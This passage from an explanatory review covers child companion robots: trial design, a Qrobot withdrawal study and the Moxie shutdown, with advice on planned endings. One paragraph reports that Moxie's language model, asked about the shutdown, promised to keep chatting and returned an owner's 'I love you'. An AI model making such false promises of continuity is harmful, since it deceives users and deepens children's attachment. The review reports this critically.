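None of these studies shows whether an LLM robot helps children more than a scripted one. David and colleagues did not use a language model, and Kian and colleagues did not test children. The MiRo-E and ELLA studies tested language models with children but had no comparison group.

A useful trial would give the same exercises to three groups of children, one with a scripted robot, one with an LLM robot and one with a parent or therapist and no robot. Comparing the two robots would isolate the effect of the language model, while the third group would show whether either robot was worth using. The researchers should keep the model and prompt fixed throughout, and test how well the children use the skills with other people some weeks after the last session.

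The trial would also have to be much larger than existing ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that two equally good treatments differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.3², or 190 children in each group. David and colleagues had around 35 per group. Several clinics could share the work, particularly if they used a cheap robot like Blossom.

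Trials should measure harm separately, because average scores can improve even if a few children get dangerous advice. Suppose 35 children each had eight sessions and the robot never gave a harmful reply. The true rate could still be about 1 in 93 sessions, using the standard approximation of three divided by the number of sessions. In a clinic with 20 sessions a week, that would be roughly one harmful reply every five weeks. Clinicians would therefore have to review transcripts from many more sessions, and researchers should test the same model and prompt on simulated children in crisis before any real child meets the robot.

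## What happens when a companion robot is taken away

Most of the studies so far tested children who still had the robot. Meng and colleagues took it away from half the children in their trial, then compared how well the two groups got on with people. They recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had been using a Qrobot at home for no more than three months. Qrobot is a small desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of QQ, a Chinese messaging service. It answers spoken questions, turns its head, tells stories and runs quizzes, including picture games in which children name a character's feelings. Families used the robot as they liked, without a therapist or set programme.

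### Eight weeks with and without the robot

The researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to go without it for eight weeks. Parents in the second group stored it out of sight and out of reach. At the start, halfway through and at the end, parents or other guardians filled in questionnaires about the child's social motivation (how much the child seeks and enjoys company), empathy and anxiety. The children rated their own anxiety and low mood, usually with an adult reading the questions aloud. They also took a test of how well they could identify people's feelings from pictures of their eyes.

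| Measure | Source | Kept the robot, start to end | Robot removed, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (higher is better) | Parent | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 |
| Empathy (higher is better) | Parent | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 |
| Reading feelings from eyes (out of 28) | Child's test | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | Parent | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 |
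| Anxiety and low mood (lower is better) | Child | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 |

The starting scores cover all 40 children, but the final scores cover only 37. At the end, the groups differed significantly on all five measures. Children who kept the robot were less anxious, while those without it did better on the three social measures.

The parents' stories fit these scores. In the third week without the robot, one boy started bringing his parents picture books to read, and he sometimes tried to join other children at the playground. A girl covered her mother with her blanket and told her to rest. Among the families that kept the robot, one boy still took it into a corner when guests came. Another could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

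### Engagement without transfer

The children who kept Qrobot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, and their parents reported that most used it daily or almost daily. But the same children's social motivation fell by about 5 points. Meng and colleagues conclude that high engagement does not guarantee social transfer, in which children use with people what they have practised with a robot.

Substitution risk is the danger that a child's social interest stays with the robot and does not carry over to family or friends. It differs from displacement, in which the robot takes up time the child would otherwise spend with people. The trial could not establish displacement because nobody logged how the families spent their time.

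Meng and colleagues suggest that the children were in a "comfort trap". A robot is predictable, always available and easy to please. This may calm an anxious child, but it also gives the child less practice with people, who are often none of these things. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

### How much was due to the robot's absence?

The differences are surprisingly large. On social motivation, the groups diverged by about 13 points in eight weeks, or more than two standard deviations. Putting the robot away seems unlikely to do that by itself. The parents knew which group they were in, and those who had just put the robot away may have been looking for signs of a more sociable child. The eye test, where the groups diverged by nearly 4 points, is the most convincing of the social results because parents' hopes could less easily affect it.

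After the robot was removed, 11 of the 18 parents in this group who stayed in the study described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine described more time with tablets or television. The children may have benefited from their parents' attention rather than from the robot's absence. A third group that kept the robot and got the same extra attention would have helped to separate these two explanations.

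Anxiety also changed in an unexpected way. The children who kept the robot already had it before the trial began, so nothing changed for them, but their own ratings of anxiety and low mood fell by more than a third. Those who lost it became no more anxious. Perhaps the robot's calming effect builds up over months, or perhaps families were relieved to be in the group that kept it. Meng and colleagues treat the children's own ratings cautiously because many of them were so young.

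The trial also had no group that had never used a robot. The children who did best may have learned something from Qrobot and applied it after the robot was gone. If so, the trial supports lending a robot for a limited time rather than avoiding robots.

Parents did not report lasting distress after the removal. One child asked a few times where the robot was and adapted after about a week. But the researchers had warned parents to expect questions and disappointment, advised them on how to respond, and let them pause the study if a child stayed upset. Families could also have the robot back after eight weeks. Losing a robot under these conditions is much gentler than losing one permanently after years of use.

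### A talking robot, but probably no language model

Meng and colleagues describe Qrobot as voice-driven and connected to cloud services, but do not mention an LLM. The product is much older than today's chatbots. According to TechNode (2012), the first Qrobots shipped in August 2011 and could hold simple conversations about topics such as news and weather. Huang (2012) reported in *SIAT, Tencent release new entertainment robots* that a children's edition followed in November 2012. An online update could have added a language model since then, but nothing in Meng and colleagues' study suggests that one did.

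The trial is therefore evidence about having a talking companion at home, not about language models or their prompts. A robot that can chat about anything might hold a child's interest for longer and be more likely to take the place of people. But a language model could also follow an instruction to send the child to a person after every game. Only a trial with an LLM robot could show which effect is stronger.

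### Moxie, a friend that depended on a server

Moxie used a language model, and nobody had planned its end. The Californian company Embodied released the robot in 2020 for children aged 5 to 10. It was about 36 centimetres tall, with a round head and big animated eyes, and cost $799 in its last year.

Children heard that Moxie came from the Global Robotics Laboratory on a mission to learn how to be a good friend to humans, and that they were its mentors. In *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie*, a paper written largely by company staff, Hurst, Baynes and colleagues (2020) explain that children would learn by teaching the robot and then use the skills with other people. To limit use, the robot acted tired and went to sleep if a child tried to do too much at once, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*.

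Embodied promoted Moxie more strongly as a friend when it announced a version with LLMs. It called the robot "a tutor, friend, and mentor" and advertised long-term memory, "making kids feel like they are building a lasting relationship with Moxie" (Embodied, 2024).

That relationship depended on remote servers, so Moxie could talk only as long as Embodied could pay for them. Axios' *Moxie is an AI robot offering kids a supportive companion* (2024) reported that Moxie combined guided conversation with LLMs, and that it analysed video on the device but sent audio to the cloud. Mozilla's privacy review described OpenAI's technology as the driving force behind the robot's personality. Parents could withdraw consent to data collection, but the robot would then stop working.

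### A few days' notice

In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn. The company gave no exact date in its *Closing FAQs* but said Moxie would probably stop working within days. The robot would lose all its interactive functions, the parent app would close and no staff would remain to answer questions. Embodied offered no refunds, though it hoped to prioritise refunds for purchases from the previous 30 days if it found a buyer. It also said its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

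Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* found no mention of the closure on the company's home pages, where the shop listed Moxie as sold out. The company had apparently sent its FAQ link directly to existing customers.

To help parents explain the closure, Embodied supplied a letter from the Global Robotics Lab, the fictional organisation that had sent Moxie on its mission. This kept the story consistent, which may comfort a small child. But a child could reasonably ask why the lab doesn't fix Moxie, and to answer truthfully, a parent has to abandon the story and explain that the company ran out of money.

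Some children were very upset when Moxie shut down. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why the robot would no longer talk to them, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that some of these videos had gone viral. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found 11 separate videos about the shutdown in a search of three video platforms. The videos cannot show how long such distress lasted, or how common it was among the tens of thousands of families Moxie had reached, since parents whose children hardly minded had little reason to post anything.

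An owner asked Moxie, whose replies came from a language model, whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said it liked the idea because "we can keep chatting and have fun together", although Embodied had said that the robot would no longer work. When she said she loved it, Moxie said it loved her too and asked whether she wanted to share a memory before they said goodbye.

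A language model has no information that its service is about to close unless somebody provides it. Here, the owner's question supplied part of the news, and the robot responded with a farewell and a promise to carry on, which a child might well believe.

### OpenMoxie and a robot that forgot

Embodied had told families that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. Later that month, it announced in a letter published by OSnews that former technical staff were trying to do so. Their program, OpenMoxie, would run on a family's own computer and provide basic functions. AppleInsider explained that owners first had to install an urgent update on the robot.

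Embodied announced in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by 30 January at the latest. It had no customer support left, so it directed families to a setup guide, a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Yang and colleagues dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control. This seems harsh on the former staff, who gave some families a way to keep the robot working, but parents who couldn't set up a server gained little.

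The changing dates may also have caused trouble, although an extra month is welcome. A family that believed the first warning could have said goodbye in December and still had a talking robot in January, so some children may have had to say goodbye twice.

Moxie later returned under a new owner. According to Moxie Robots' *About Us*, Kush Taneja founded a separate company in 2025 that acquired the rights to the robot. Moxie Robots offers to reactivate most old robots for $39 a month or $348 a year. The robots still need an internet connection, so they could stop working again if this company fails or a family can no longer afford the subscription.

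The new company did not receive Embodied's data, and it warns parents that Moxie will not remember their child. This is good for privacy, since Embodied's terms would have allowed a buyer to acquire the children's data. But for the child, a robot they knew as a friend comes back looking the same and doesn't recognise them. Parents would need to explain this before switching the robot on.

### Is a companion worth the risk?

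A companion robot can get a child to practise, and what the child learns sometimes carries over to interactions with other people. One autistic girl in *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use for Children* was reluctant to play with the robot Kiwi at first, but later wanted to talk about it at school. Her parents said this led her to interact more with other pupils, whereas she had previously talked mainly with adults. Another child liked that Kiwi "does not make me feel bad when I get problems wrong".

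Embodied reported similar benefits in its 2024 press release. A parent said that their autistic 7-year-old now often tried to greet other children at school. The company also said that 71 per cent of children improved in social skills and behaviour after a month, but it did not give the number of children or a comparison with children who had no robot. Hurst and colleagues' six-week study also found significant improvements, but it had only 12 children and took place before Moxie used LLMs.

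Meng and colleagues stress that anxiety is widespread among autistic children and that reducing it is worthwhile even without social gains. If a robot helps a child recover from a meltdown in 20 minutes instead of 30, as one parent in their trial described, the whole family benefits.

The qualities that make a companion robot useful also make it hard to lose. A child who feels close to a robot may practise more with it, but may also turn to it first when upset, like the girl who tried to wake MiRo-E while her father sat beside her. If the robot is then taken away, the child loses both a friend and a way of calming down.

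Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children's distress over losing Moxie and asked who was responsible. They most often named the company, but many also blamed parents for allowing the attachment. Slightly more supported a duty to continue the service than opposed one. Some thought the attachment was unhealthy, while others compared the loss to a pet's death and saw it as part of growing up. The participants had just watched the saddest clips and were not from the families involved, so their views are weak evidence of what children need.

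Comparing a companion robot to a pet is useful but has limits. Parents know from the start that a hamster will die, and can usually explain why it did. Unlike a hamster, a robot can also tell a child that it loves them and will keep chatting from the shelf.

A child can practise social skills without a robot friend. In *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026), 28 children aged 9 to 11 joined a simulated group chat in which two LLM characters argued over a "boys only" birthday party. A third character, a mentor, prompted the children to stop and think about how a message might affect someone. After one session, the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages, but there was no comparison group, and feeling more able to cope doesn't show that they would cope better. Because the program had children practise for conversations with other children, losing access to it would probably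 not feel like losing a friend.

A companion role therefore seems easiest to justify when it is temporary and has a clear purpose, such as helping an anxious child through the first weeks of a programme. An open-ended role is harder to justify for a lonely child, who may enjoy the robot most but will also have the fewest people to turn to when it is taken away.

### What the prompt needs for a planned ending

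Preparing a child for the robot's removal has to start in the first conversation. The prompt should stop the robot from promising to be there forever, and the robot should say how long it will stay when it introduces itself. For most children, it would be enough to say, "I'm a machine, and I'm here to practise with you until the summer holidays."

The robot should become less important over time. Meng and colleagues propose activities that need a parent or sibling to take part, and ending each game with a small task that involves another person, such as asking someone how they feel today. The robot could start a breathing exercise and soon hand it over to the parent. Its sessions should also get shorter, and ordinary software can enforce this. Meng and colleagues have not tested these ideas, but most of them would be easy to write into a prompt.

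Before the final week, somebody has to add the end date to the prompt, with answers to questions the child is likely to ask. The prompt could say, "If the child asks what will happen, say 'I'll stop talking on Friday. You didn't do anything wrong. Dad knows our breathing game.' Never ask the child to save you. Never say that you will miss the child or come back." The goodbye itself is a bad time for a language model to improvise, so it should be a fixed script.

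A robot's last movement also affects how people interpret its shutdown. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws beside a robotic arm for about two minutes and then switched it off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, and most of them said the arm had died. For the others, the arm slowly folded up first, and most of them said it went to sleep. If people react like this to an industrial arm after two minutes, a child could be very upset to see a robot friend suddenly collapse.

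A slow, gentle movement is probably better, but "asleep" is a poor way to explain a permanent shutdown. Moxie regularly went to sleep and woke up again, so a young child could wait weeks for it to wake. The robot can lower its head slowly while a parent says plainly that it has stopped working and won't start again.

### What the family and the provider need to do

Parents should know the end date before the child meets the robot. They also need to learn the exercises themselves so they can continue them with the child after the robot is gone. It makes sense to decide in advance who or what will replace the robot in the child's day, because half of the parents in Meng and colleagues' withdrawal group reported more screen time. Parents should also have a therapist to call if the child sleeps badly or stays upset.

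The family may want to keep the robot itself. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children outgrew it. Some families still charged it or displayed it somewhere meaningful. Once a child understands that the robot no longer talks, it can become a keepsake, like an old teddy bear.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends managing a robot's memory throughout its use, partly because old data can become inaccurate as the child changes. When the robot is taken away, the provider has to delete or archive the remaining data. A sensible compromise would be to let the family save a few things, such as favourite stories and exercises that worked, before the provider deletes the rest.

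The provider needs to give notice and have the money to keep its promises. When Amazon ended support for its Astro robot in 2024, it refunded the $2,350 price, according to Popular Science. Embodied could not afford refunds, so a promise of refunds in its terms of service would have helped little. Yang and colleagues suggest insurance or funds held in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until families need it.

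Keeping the robot running for three months after a closure announcement need not cost much. Moxie Robots' annual plan works out at $29 a month. If that covers the running costs, three months would cost no more than $87 per child, or about 11 per cent of Moxie's original price. The provider would also have to pay a few people to answer parents' questions.

Yang and colleagues also want companion robots to keep some functions when their servers close. According to Popular Science, this probably isn't practical for a robot that relies on cloud AI. Free conversation would be difficult to preserve on hardware like Moxie's, but a breathing exercise or a bedtime story doesn't need a language model. Designers could store both on the robot from the start, along with the scripted goodbye, so that a child would still hear the goodbye if the company closed overnight.
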